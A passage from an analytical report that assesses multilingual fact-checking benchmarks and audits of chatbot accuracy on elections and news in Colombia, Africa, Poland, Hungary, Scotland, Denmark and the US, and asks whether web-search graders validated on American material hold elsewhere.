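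| CommunityFact | 5 | Not recorded | 82% | Volunteers on X | Native | Yes |

### How 117 Colombian towns became global coverage

Every SimpleQA question must have a single, indisputable answer that doesn't change over time. This makes scoring easy, but it rules out much of current politics, such as who leads the opposition this month or whether a tax cut raised wages. The political questions that remain are mostly a matter of record, such as what year a former president of Pakistan became Speaker of the National Assembly. OpenAI also selected questions partly because GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 struggled with them, so the set is not a representative sample of any kind of fact.

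Zahra and colleagues counted 362 questions (8.4%) on the Global South. Of these, 128 are about Colombia, and 117 of those ask when a municipality was founded. They traced all 117 to one contributor. The rest of the Global South accounts for 234 questions (5.4%).

Of the 362 questions about the Global South, 117 ask for Colombian founding dates, so the set covers fewer countries and subjects than its size suggests. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions correctly, and its developer then adds a table of those dates to the training data. If the model now gets all 117 right, its score on the Global South rises to about 59%, although its answers about Kenya, Pakistan and even Colombian politics are no better.

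The contributor may have had a sensible reason for this, since a list of towns and dates makes it easy to write many questions that satisfy OpenAI's rules. Counting questions per contributor, and per subject within each country, would reveal the problem, which a count of countries would miss. Writing questions this way also makes the sources look more varied than they are. Only 159 of SimpleQA's 15,401 source links lead to Wikipedias in languages other than English, and 72 of those lead to Spanish articles on Colombian municipalities.

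Anyone can check these counts against the public dataset, though the total for the Global South depends on which countries are included. Much of the rest of the audit depends on a rating scheme that Zahra and colleagues devised, which gives each question 0 to 2 points on six kinds of cultural narrowness, such as relying on English sources or leaving no room for oral history. A program applied the scheme to the whole benchmark, and two people rated a sample of 52 questions. The two raters' agreement was high (0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) on whether a question requires one indisputable answer. Their agreement was −0.40, worse than chance, on whether a question ignores the Global South or treats it in colonial terms, even after they had tried to reconcile their differences.

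The audit's most striking claim, that every SimpleQA question requires English-language archives, is one of these ratings. But the audit gave each question only 1 point out of 2 for reliance on English, and its scheme defines 1 point as meaning that alternatives exist. The tally of links behind the rating is also doubtful. English Wikipedia, other English-language sources and non-English Wikipedias add up to 100%, which would mean that none of the links led to a Spanish-language newspaper or town website. That seems very unlikely, because 117 of the questions are about Colombian towns.

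Zahra and colleagues also wrote 50 questions, which scored much better than SimpleQA under their scheme. This shows only that the scheme rewards the qualities they designed it to reward. The finding about Colombia doesn't depend on the scheme and is more useful to evaluators.

### Native questions in eleven languages

Chen and colleagues had native speakers write 1,064 questions from sources such as France's official legal website, CNN Indonesia and Japan's National Diet Library. Every answer had to be settled by the end of 2023. The questions cover history, beliefs, customs, language and cultural products, but mention political institutions only in passing.

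A search for English pages that directly answered the 913 non-English questions found them for only 43 (4.7%). A grader that searched only in English would have little evidence to use. But the questions are designed to test knowledge that is hard to reach through English, so the share is surely higher for national politics, which foreign news agencies report on.

Search helped only modestly. It raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and the smaller Doubao 2.0 Lite by 4 to 5 percentage points but did not improve DeepSeek V3.2's score. In a separate comparison, translating the questions into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5, searching in the original language raised it to 25.9, and doing both raised it to 25.8. The tests used a single search pipeline on a few models, so a current search agent might gain more.

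Models also ranked differently on different benchmarks. Among the models that Chen and colleagues compared on several benchmarks, Qwen3.5 Plus came second on both SimpleQA and Chinese SimpleQA but eighth on MSQA. An evaluator who chose a grader for its SimpleQA score could therefore pick one that is relatively weak on questions about the countries MSQA covers.

Some of the low scores may reflect unanswered questions more than wrong answers. Chen and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4.7 "collapses" in Chinese and Thai, where it scored 11.3 and 16.9 out of 100. Their score penalises unanswered questions. Across all languages, the model declined to answer 38.8% of questions and was right on 64.5% of the rest, second only to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its scores in Chinese and Thai may well be low mostly because it answered fewer questions in those languages.

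MSQA scores aren't directly comparable across languages, because the Thai and Portuguese questions are easier on average and the Japanese ones harder. The benchmark is therefore better suited to comparing models within a language than to finding which language a model handles worst.

### Ten African languages, one step at a time

*AfrIFact* contains 18,256 claims, but about half are the same 848 health claims in eleven languages. Annotators wrote these in English from World Health Organization articles, and translators put them into Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Annotators wrote the other 8,928 claims directly in each language, using news reports and Wikipedia articles on local subjects, including political leaders, food and currencies.

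The benchmark tests retrieval, evidence extraction and verification separately. In the retrieval test, a system searches a large multilingual collection for the document behind a claim. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are highest when the right documents come first. When only documents in the claim's own language were counted, one of the strongest retrievers scored 0.61 for English health claims and averaged 0.42 for African languages. Differences in subject can't explain this gap, because the claims and documents are the same in every language. On the native claims, the same retriever scored 0.74 in English and 0.53 in African languages.

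In evidence extraction, the system gets the right document and must pick out the sentences that settle the claim. On health claims, the best score was 0.79 in English, while the best average for African languages was 0.41. Part of this gap may come from the data, because annotators marked the evidence in English and the marks were then transferred to the translations. On native claims, where annotators marked the evidence in the original language, the gap was smaller (0.76 against 0.54), and Shona reached 0.80. The best method for African languages on native claims was BM25, a decades-old formula that mostly counts matching words, which beat every neural model tested.

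Verification went better, at least for the strongest model. Given the claim and the document, GPT-5.2 chose correctly among "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information" for 88.3% of English health claims. It averaged 82.5% across the African languages, with scores from 77.4% in Wolof to 87.0% in Amharic. This drop from English is modest compared with Llama 3.1 8B's drop on the Greek and Romanian claims in EuroVerdict, though EuroVerdict uses different claims in each language.

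Many open models scored around 33%, no better than guessing. But AfriqueQwen-14B, a model adapted to African languages, rose from 34% to 77% on health claims when given three worked examples. Its low initial score was evidently due mainly to misinterpreting the task rather than to poor language ability. An evaluator who tests graders without examples might reject a usable one.

GPT-5.2's average on African-language health claims fell from 82.5% to 78.6% when the relevant sentences were marked, even though this should also have helped. The paper suggests that marked evidence makes models more conservative, so they answer "not enough information" more often. On native claims, the average rose slightly, from 79.6% to 81.9%.

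The labels in *AfrIFact* record whether one document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true today. If a news report from several years ago names the finance minister, a claim that repeats the name is "supported" even if somebody else now has the job. To judge whether the claim is still true, a web-search grader would have to check the report's date and look for a newer source.

### Fact-checkers' verdicts as the answer key

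X-FACT still covers more languages than the other benchmarks in the table. It has 31,189 claims, ranging from 7,941 in Portuguese to 80 in Sinhala. Gupta and Srikumar collected verdicts from 85 fact-checking websites, then dropped 54 where a single label made up more than 80% of the verdicts. That leaves at most 31 websites, although later papers still give the number as 85. Dropping the 54 websites made the data better for training models, but it removed the many organisations that publish almost only debunkings.

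The evidence for each claim in X-FACT is a set of short snippets from five Google results. In 2021, the best model scored 41.9 out of 100 with snippets, while a version given only the claim and details such as the speaker and the website scored 39.4. Gupta and Srikumar checked 100 Hindi examples by hand to see why the snippets helped so little. They judged that the snippets were enough to settle 45% of the claims, and that the full pages would have been enough for 83%.

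*SEEK* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models passages from the full pages. The best score rose to 0.67 out of 1 on languages and websites the models had seen in training. It fell to 0.41 on new websites in familiar languages and to 0.30 on new languages. Translating everything into English raised the score on new languages to 0.37 but didn't help on familiar ones.

Most of the drop therefore occurred before the language changed. Fact-checkers apply their ratings differently, so a model that has learned how one website rates claims can misjudge how another will. Some of this drop may be an artefact, since two of the seven labels never occur in the test on new websites. Even the 0.67 overstates performance, because the full pages can include the fact-check itself. In Kumar and colleagues' Hindi example, the source page says that the viral story is misleading. X-FACT is now mostly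 of historical interest, because its claims are at least five years old and a grader with search could look up many of the verdicts.

CheckThat! 2026 covers Arabic, English, French, German and Spanish, but none of its three tasks covers all five. The first task, in English, French and German, is to identify the scientific paper that a post on X mentions without linking to it. The second, in English (8,000 claims), Arabic (3,260) and Spanish (2,808), is to give verdicts on claims containing numbers or dates. The third, in English, is to write a complete fact-checking article, given the verdict and the evidence.

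The task on numerical claims is the most relevant to political grading, since politicians often cite budgets, crime rates and unemployment figures. But Struß and colleagues give teams the evidence, along with 20 chains of reasoning per claim, all written by GPT-4o mini. Teams rank these chains by how well they lead to the right verdict. They can also search the evidence collection, which is much easier than finding a statistical office's figures on the open web.

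Results from the task on scientific papers show that a multilingual score can reveal little about how well a system checks political claims. *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that scored 0.79 in French, 0.78 in English and 0.72 in German, where 1 means that the right paper always came first. The scores are close, but the system searched the same collection of papers in all three languages. Checking political claims in French and German would require different laws, newspapers and statistics.

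### Searching for recent political claims

CommunityFact contains 15,992 claims in English, French, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish, drawn from posts and the notes that volunteers wrote about them in 2025. Of these claims, 13,059 are about politics and the rest are about finance. Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to turn each post and its note into claims that make sense on their own. A claim from the post counts as false if the note refutes it, and a claim that the note supports counts as true.

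Search substantially raised the scores of the three models that could use it. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5-nano rose from 38 to 76, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 68 to 78, and Grok 4.3 from 54 to 84. Grok reached only 72 when it could reason at length but not search. On political claims, Grok with search scored 89 in Japanese, 86 in English, 83 in Portuguese, 82 in French and 80 in Spanish. English had no clear advantage, though the claims differed between languages. Grok's lead may come partly from finding the notes themselves, since it relied heavily on social platforms.

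The models often cited different websites from those the volunteers cited. The overlap was 0.62 for Grok, 0.13 for GPT-5-nano and 0.04 for Gemini. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models choose sources poorly and that guiding them towards the sources people prefer improves their verdicts. When the researchers supplied the links from each note, Grok gained 2.0 points and GPT-5-nano gained 1.5, while Gemini lost 0.7, a drop that could be due to chance.

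The overlap figures are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. Grok cited about 22 pages per claim and GPT-5-nano about one, so Grok had far more chances to match. Many of Gemini's links led to Google's own search pages, so we can't tell from them what Gemini read. Gemini also scored higher than GPT-5-nano despite its smaller overlap.

Supplying the links improved scores only modestly, even though the links came from the notes that determined the labels. GPT-5-nano's overlap rose from 0.13 to 0.56, but its score barely changed. Different sources can often support the same verdict, so an evaluator shouldn't treat unfamiliar sources as proof of a mistake.

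The way X selects the notes is a bigger limitation for political use. A note becomes public only when raters with different viewpoints find it helpful, so claims that divide people along party lines are less likely to enter the benchmark. Singh and colleagues compared a sample of labels with independent judgments and found 90.3% agreement. Some disagreements concerned contested legal or historical questions, such as the status of Kashmir. Many claims given to a grader for national politics will raise such questions, and "true" or "false" is often too crude an answer.

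### What translation loses

A fluent translation can still change a claim's legal meaning. In Poland, a party needs 5% of the vote to win seats in the Sejm, but parties that register together as a "koalicyjny komitet wyborczy" (coalition electoral committee) need 8%. In 2019, three left-wing parties ran together as the Left but registered under the name of one of them, so the 5% threshold applied.

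The Polish claim that the Left did not register a coalition electoral committee in 2019 is true. A translator who wants natural English might write, "The Left did not run as a coalition in 2019." English-language articles describe the Left as a coalition of three parties, so a grader would find plenty of evidence that the translated claim is false. If the benchmark keeps the Polish label "true", the evaluator will count a "false" verdict as the grader's error, even though the translation caused it.

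Benchmark builders more often translate questions from English, and the bigger loss is then in the topics covered. A translated set of American questions won't include one about Poland's 8% threshold. Global-MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 42 languages, has this problem. Zahra and colleagues cite a finding that 84.9% of its geographic questions focus on North America or Europe.

Translation can still help separate language from national context. An evaluator could take claims originally made in Polish and have someone who knows Polish law translate them into English. A grader that fails only on the Polish versions has a language problem, while one that fails on both probably lacks the political context or can't find the sources.

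### Which benchmarks are useful for current national politics?

CommunityFact is the only benchmark in the table that directly tests a grader on recent political claims with open search. Its pipeline can produce new editions from newer notes, which reduces the risk that models have already seen the answers. But the benchmark's five languages account for 90.1% of the helpful notes about text, so an edition in Polish or Swahili would have little material.

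The benchmark also can't measure coverage, because models have to answer "true" or "false". A grader that sensibly leaves a third of its Peruvian claims undecided would have to guess on that third. Since the benchmark doesn't record countries, a score of 80 in Spanish could combine a good result on Spain with a bad one on Peru. Sorting the claims by country would be fairly easy, because GPT-5.5 had instructions to include the places and jurisdictions needed to check each claim.

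*AfrIFact*, EuroVerdict and the numerical claims in CheckThat! are useful for testing single steps of fact-checking. A grader that can't read a supplied document in Hausa won't do better with one it has to find. None of these benchmarks tests open search, so a good score is only a minimum requirement. The *Global-Liar* statements allow a comparison between regions, but they are old and their answers are online.

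SimpleQA and MSQA measure how well a model remembers facts, which is different from how well it checks claims. A model can know when a Colombian town was founded and still misjudge a claim about last week's vote in Bogotá. With a good search, a model could check both facts without remembering either.

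## How accurate are AI answers about elections and news outside the United States and English?

In audits from 2025 and 2026, between 12% and 36% of AI answers about elections and news contained wrong or outdated information. Answers to the same questions were worse in Spanish than in English. Nobody has compared countries well enough to say how much accuracy falls outside the United States, but answers about Scotland were often wrong even though everything was in English.

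In these audits, people graded AI answers, so the results measure how well chatbots answer, not how well automated graders check claims. Both tasks involve searching the web and reading the results, so mistakes such as trusting an old page or applying another country's rules probably carry over. Omissions mostly don't, because a grader only has to judge the claim it is given. A chatbot can leave out uncertain points, while a grader has to judge claims somebody else chose, though each claim gives it something specific to search for.

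The audits' percentages don't show how often a grader would be wrong, because the audits count answers that contain errors, and one answer makes many claims. If one answer in five contains a single wrong claim, and each answer makes ten claims, only 2% of the claims are wrong. A grader that made all of the chatbot's mistakes and no others would judge 98% of the claims correctly and still miss every error.

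### The same American elections in English and Spanish

The best evidence on language comes from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue that held the country fixed and changed the language. In June 2026, the researchers asked six models 200 questions about voting in ten US states, once in English and once in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Of these questions, 150 were the kind a voter might ask, such as whether someone else can return their ballot. The other 50 were leading questions about election controversies, most of them built on false or misleading claims.

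For the ordinary questions, the researchers wrote full answers from official sources. A language model compared each response with the full answer and flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then coded the responses as complete and accurate, incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. A response was "incomplete" if everything in it was correct but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. The table shows the share of responses that were complete and accurate.

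| Model | English | Spanish | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | under 64% | over 20 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% | 23 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% | 23 points |
| All six | 71% | 55% | 16 points |

About 64% of the 16-point gap came from incomplete answers, a problem that wouldn't affect a grader. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish. That six-point rise is the better guide to grading, and it is still sizeable, at half the English rate.

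The widest gap reported for a single question was on whether people can vote by mail. 77% of the English answers were complete and accurate, compared with 42% of the Spanish ones. But the English and Spanish versions of the question weren't always equivalent. In Michigan, only the English version also asked whether voters must request a ballot before every election. A question that asks for more detail tends to get a more complete answer, so translation may have caused part of the gap.

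Another part of the gap between English and Spanish may come from models that didn't search. All the models could search the web, but some answers cited no sources, probably because the model had answered from memory. Only a third of these answers were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. On the leading questions, about 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish answers had no linked source. If the same shares held for the ordinary questions, about 72% of the English answers with sources would be complete, compared with 64% of the Spanish ones, and the gap would be half as wide. The estimate is rough, and models may skip the search on questions they would get wrong anyway. But an evaluator can require a grader to search every time, which a voter using a chatbot can't easily do.

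The choice of sources explains much less. Government sites made up 60% of the 9,757 citations in answers to ordinary questions, and the mix was similar in both languages. GPT-5.5 took 95% of its citations from government sites and Gemini took 38%, yet they were the two most accurate models in English. A high share of official sources is therefore weak evidence that a grader's verdicts are right.

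### When five models repeat the same old rule

The questions with the most errors tended to be about rules that had recently changed. In Arizona, voters whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match election officials' records have five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave an older limit of five business days in at least one language. Models often wrote that the witness for a Minnesota absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, although the state began allowing any adult citizen in 2024. On one Pennsylvania question, all six models missed a 2025 court ruling in at least one language.

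Shared errors like these are worse for a grader than scattered ones. If an evaluator uses one of the other five models to check Gemini's correct answer about Arizona, and that model finds the same outdated rule, it will mark the correct answer false and the other chatbots' wrong answers true. Choosing a grader from a different company than the chatbot wouldn't help, because the error comes from what is easiest to find online. De la Fuente and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about Arizona, where no model scored above 70%. But in Ohio and North Carolina, scores ranged from about 30% to more than 80%, so accuracy there depended mostly on the model.

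A grader may do somewhat better than a chatbot because it checks one specific claim at a time. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on mail ballots, but officials can still accept a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about mail voting, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. But most models answered incorrectly even when asked directly how long Arizona voters have to fix a signature.

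### Refuting false claims about elections

The leading questions are closer to a fact-checking grader's task, because the model has to identify and reject a doubtful claim. On these questions, the language gap almost disappeared. The six models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirmed it in 1% and 2%. Most of the remaining answers were ambiguous, and those came mainly from Muse Spark and Gemini.

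These claims were unusually easy to check because they concerned well-known American controversies, such as voting machines and noncitizen voters, that fact-checkers have covered for years. Models did better on specific stories about past fraud than on vaguer worries, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to new or local claims that few people have checked. Almost every claim was also false, which makes a high refutation rate easy to reach.

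Refuting the claim isn't always correct, even in this test. Five of the six models failed to refute the claim in a question about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's mail ballots) in North Carolina. The test has two such questions, and one mentions illegal harvesting in the state's 9th District in 2018. That did happen, and the state ordered a new election because of it. If the models failed on this question, they may have been right not to refute the claim.

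The grading of these answers was also weaker. A language model coded all 600, and people checked a sample of about 30 (5%). They put the model's accuracy at 92% to 100%, but 30 answers are too few to show whether it was equally accurate in both languages. People coded the answers to the ordinary questions, and analysts rechecked 300 from the questions where the English and Spanish codes differed most. Rechecking can catch gaps between the languages caused by inconsistent coding, but not Spanish errors that both the coders and the analysts missed.

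The study tested five of the six models through an API, the interface programmers use, rather than the apps voters use. AI companies often object to this. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested models the same way, OpenAI and Google replied that the results didn't reflect what ordinary users see. For assessing graders, however, API testing is an advantage, because evaluators normally run graders through an API too.

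### What does the broadcasters' 45% figure mean?

The audit with the most languages is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini (2.5 Flash) and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. All four could search the web. Journalists from each broadcaster graded the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and editorializing.

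Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue, though not always a factual error. Sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with at most 24% for any other assistant. The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible, and Gemini often named the broadcaster without linking to any of its articles. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

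Newer assistants are probably better than this. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in the six months before this study.

The EBU announced that assistants misrepresent news "no matter which language, territory, or AI platform is tested". This means that journalists found problems in every language, not that the problems were equally common in each. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across participants, and the share with significant accuracy problems ranged from 8% to 40%. Each participant graded about 120 answers. If the true rate of significant issues had been 45% everywhere, chance alone would have spread the results from roughly 36% to 54%, so chance doesn't explain all of the variation.

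The cause of these differences is unknown. The EBU warns that it didn't design the study to compare countries or languages, or to separate the possible causes. Assistants may know some languages better than others, and some broadcasters' websites may be easier to search. Some journalists may also have been stricter than others, despite efforts to make them apply the same standards. The range of 26% to 67% is therefore not evidence that assistants are more than twice as reliable in some languages as in others.

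English answers were significantly more likely to include at least one source link, a result that doesn't depend on the journalists' judgment because a program can check for links. The gap between English and other languages is larger than this comparison shows, because English was compared with all languages combined, including English. But missing links were mostly a problem with Gemini, which gave no direct source in 42% of its answers to the shared questions. Those answers alone make up about a tenth of all answers from the four assistants, so the advantage of English may largely reflect how Gemini behaved in 2025. A missing link also doesn't make an answer wrong, although an evaluator can't check a grader's verdicts if it gives no sources.

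The 30 questions are a poor test of AI answers about national politics. They were about stories of worldwide interest, such as how Donald Trump calculated his tariffs and who the Pope is, and the organisers favoured subjects that most of the broadcasters had covered. Asking about American tariffs in Lithuanian tests the language but requires hardly any knowledge of Lithuania. Broadcasters could add questions about their own countries, but the main figures don't include these.

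Some individual mistakes are more useful for judging graders than the totals. When asked in Portugal who had won the parliamentary election, Copilot described the 2024 election instead of the one held a few weeks before the question. Perplexity told Czech Radio that surrogacy is illegal in Czechia, but Czech law neither bans nor permits it. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website and concluded that, according to GPB, Musk had not. A grader makes the same mistake if it treats a claim as refuted because a search found nothing about it.

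### Can chatbots match Hungarian voters to parties?

Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) is a preliminary report on Hungary's April 2026 election. Liberties, a civil rights group based in Berlin, wrote a voter profile for each of the five parties running, exactly matching that party's positions. It gave the profiles to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini and asked either whom to vote for or how closely the profile matched each party. The full sample has 200 answers, but only ten for each combination of profile, chatbot and question type. The report covers the profiles for Fidesz, then in government, and Tisza, the opposition party that went on to win.

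When asked whom to vote for, Gemini chose Fidesz in all ten answers for the Fidesz profile, but chose Tisza in only one of ten for the Tisza profile. ChatGPT chose Fidesz in five of ten answers for the Fidesz profile and never chose Tisza for the Tisza profile. It mentioned Tisza in only two of those ten Tisza-profile answers, and in five it named the Democratic Coalition, a small opposition party, as the closest match. Ten answers per profile is a small sample, but it is enough to show that Gemini treated the two profiles differently.

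Liberties overstates its results when it writes in its summary that the chatbots consistently identified the Fidesz profile, since only Gemini did. Arning (2026), in *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI*, a summary for the same group, concludes that the models end up favouring the ruling party, Fidesz. The models did overlook its main rival, but ChatGPT also failed to pick Fidesz for half of the Fidesz profiles.

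Outdated information is a likely cause. Tisza was almost unknown until Péter Magyar joined it in 2024, so older training data would contain little about it. Both chatbots also kept discussing parties that weren't running, such as Momentum. Liberties doesn't give the model versions or say whether the chatbots searched the web, but the answers look like they came from training data. That can't be the whole explanation, however, because Gemini gave Tisza a score in 90% of its answers when asked for percentages, yet still rarely matched the party to its own positions.

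The full study came out in July. In *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, Simon reports the same failures to match parties and adds that identical questions often got very different answers. None of this directly measures factual accuracy, since a grader couldn't mark "you should vote for Tisza" true or false.

Lakmusz's *Before and after the Hungarian elections* describes a smaller test that is much closer to grading. Hungarian fact-checkers built the parties' campaign messages into questions, such as whom to vote for to stop Brussels from taking away pension payments. Grok repeated false or misleading parts of Fidesz's messages in five of eight answers, and Gemini did so in half. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't accept any of them. With Tisza's messages, Copilot made five errors and the other three chatbots made one each.

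With so few questions, some of these differences are probably due to chance. If they are real, a grader based on Grok would be too lenient towards Fidesz, and one based on Copilot would be too lenient towards Tisza. An evaluator comparing the two parties' honesty could then get opposite results from two graders with similar overall accuracy.

### Scotland, where the language is English

Scotland is a useful test because its politics are local but its language is English. For *Electoral Hallucinations* (2026), the British think tank Demos tested five services before the Scottish Parliament election in May. It asked each service 75 questions about three constituencies on 27 March, according to Robinson in *A Scottish Post*. Of the responses, 34.1% contained a factual error and 55.6% were entirely accurate. The remaining tenth presumably gave no usable answer.

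The error rates were 56% for Replika, 46% for ChatGPT, 22% for Gemini and 9% for Grok, which would put Google's AI Overviews at about 37%. Replika is a companion chatbot that nobody would choose as a grader, and without it the average falls to about 29%. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok matters more than the average, because both answered the same questions in the same language. Robinson doesn't give the model versions or search settings, so ChatGPT may have done worse because it searched less often.

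Several errors did not involve a foreign language. One answer told voters to bring identification, which is compulsory in UK Parliament elections but not in Scottish Parliament elections. This is the same kind of mistake as applying the US Senate's rules to Poland. Lepper (2026) reported that ChatGPT got the election date wrong by more than two months. Another answer said people were still under investigation for fraud after they had been cleared.

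BBC Wales found similar problems before the Welsh election, which was held on the same day. Chatbots placed fictional voters in the wrong constituency and named candidates who weren't standing. Gemini suggested a member of the Welsh parliament who had died in 2025. Wales had just replaced all its constituencies, so old pages were especially misleading.

### Denmark without web search

The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* describes the third of the country audits, led by Stephanie Brandl. In February and March 2026, her team tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, which relied only on what they had learned in training. The models took positions on statements from Danish election quizzes and recommended parties to fictional voters, whom the researchers created from real candidates' answers.

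All the models placed themselves in the centre or to its left. They recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance too often, while some never made the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats a first choice. Outdated knowledge doesn't explain this pattern as well as it does in Hungary, because the Moderates are a new party and Venstre is one of Denmark's oldest. Models may recommend parties with one clear position, such as the far left, the centre or low taxes, more readily than broader parties on the right.

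The study provides little evidence about graders with web search. It didn't measure factual accuracy, and a left-leaning answer to a quiz doesn't prove that a model would misjudge a right-wing politician's claim about unemployment. Still, the study is a reason to compare a grader's error rates on claims from different parties.

### Language, local knowledge or an old page?

The errors in these audits have different causes, though some have more than one.

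| Cause | Examples | Likely effect on a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | Spanish answers that confuse polling places with county election offices; answers to a Georgian broadcaster based on English summaries | Misreads a term or misses local evidence |
| Missing local knowledge | Voter identification in Scotland; surrogacy law in Czechia | Applies the wrong country's rule |
| Outdated pages or memory | The Arizona deadline; Portugal's 2024 election; Hungarian parties that weren't running | Marks a true new claim false |

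Translating everything into English removes only the first kind. Local knowledge matters in English too, as the Scottish example shows. Outdated information appeared in every audit that checked facts about elections, and in the American study it accounted for about half of the wrong answers in English. It is probably a bigger problem in smaller countries, where searches return less domestic news and an old page may be one of the few results.

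Some of the worst errors don't fit the table. Replika invented a Scottish candidate and an expenses scandal. A grader is less likely to invent things like this because it doesn't have to come up with names or stories. When it checks an invented candidate against the official list, it should find that the person isn't on it.

Error rates from different studies can't be used to rank countries, because differences in questions, models and definitions of an error can easily outweigh any difference between countries. Forum AI tested four chatbots ahead of the American midterms and found a factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That is slightly more than Demos found in Scotland and three times the rate of outdated or inaccurate answers in the English half of the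 ten-state study.

Most of the organisations behind these audits also want something from AI companies or regulators. Liberties says its research will support its campaign for stricter enforcement of EU law, and Demos wants the British government to regulate chatbots during elections. The public broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, and their own journalists did the grading. These interests can affect which services an organisation audits and which figure it reports first, though they don't change whether an election date is wrong. Demos included Replika, which raised the audit's average by more than five points. The EBU led with the 45% of answers that had a significant issue of any kind, though only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy.

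## Do findings made with a grader checked on American material hold in other countries?

A large difference in accuracy is probably real, but a small one may come from the grader. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found that in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates were less accurate than chatbots arguing for their opponents. They scored accuracy with a web-search grader, and the checks of that grader in the paper's supplement use only American material. Bias in the grader could not easily explain the American gap of 22.5 points on a 100-point scale, but a fairly modest bias could explain the whole Polish gap of 6.3 points.

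### Three elections and one kind of grader

The experiments mainly tested persuasion. In them, 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles chatted with an AI instructed to persuade them to support one of two candidates. The candidates were Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in the 2024 US election, Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre in Canada's 2025 election, and Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki in Poland's 2025 election. A search model from the company Perplexity scored the AI's statements from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Errors in these scores directly affect the accuracy results but not the persuasion results, which come from participants' own answers before and after the chat.

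| Experiment | Less accurate side | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all messages | Pro-Trump | 22.5 | Not in the supplement |
| United States, first message | Pro-Trump | 34.6 | 32.8 to 36.3 |
| Canada, standard instructions, GPT | Pro-Poilievre | 2.9 | 1.1 to 4.6 |
| Canada, all instructions and models | Pro-Poilievre | 4.7 | 3.7 to 5.8 |
| Poland, standard instructions | Pro-Nawrocki | 6.3 | 5.0 to 7.6 |

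The figures for the first American message come from a regression on individual messages. In that regression, the gap shrank to about 9 points by the last message, mostly because the pro-Trump AI became more accurate. Half of the American conversations were about the candidates' character, while the Canadian and Polish ones were all about policy. This difference in topics explains little of the difference between countries, because the American gap in the first message was still about 31 points in the policy conversations.

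The intervals reflect only how much the gap might change with a different sample of conversations. They would be just as narrow if the grader had wrongly marked down every pro-Nawrocki message by six points.

### What did the American checks test?

For their main check of the grader, Lin and colleagues used 207 online articles that an internal Facebook algorithm had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers had already rated the articles for an earlier study. The grader's ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' average rating at 0.79, while the fact-checkers' own ratings correlated with one another at 0.62.

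This comparison favors the grader, because averaging three people's ratings removes some of their individual noise. The supplement also reports a fairer figure: the grader's average correlation with each fact-checker separately is 0.69, still higher than the fact-checkers' agreement with one another.

The grader was also good at distinguishing the articles that fact-checkers mostly called true from the rest, with an AUC of 0.91. Its AUC was 0.97 on the 114 articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed and 0.79 on the 93 on which they disagreed. Claims in an election campaign are probably more like the articles on which they disagreed.

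These results are strong, but the fact-checkers rated whole articles, whereas the experiments needed scores for short persuasive messages. According to the supplement, this check also used a different model, Sonar Pro, from the one that scored the American messages, Sonar Huge. Versions of a model can differ a good deal, as when GPT-4 dropped 16 points on African claims between March and June 2023.

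The second check was about political bias. Lin and colleagues asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans whether they agreed with the grader's evaluations of 80 AI statements from the US experiment. About 20 people judged each one. Average agreement was 4.37 on a six-point scale. It was above the midpoint for all 80 statements, though the lowest average was only 3.63.

This check is useful because it used the experiment's own statements and people from both parties. But it is also lenient, because people who read a confident explanation may just agree with it. A stricter check would have asked them to rate the statements without seeing the grader's output.

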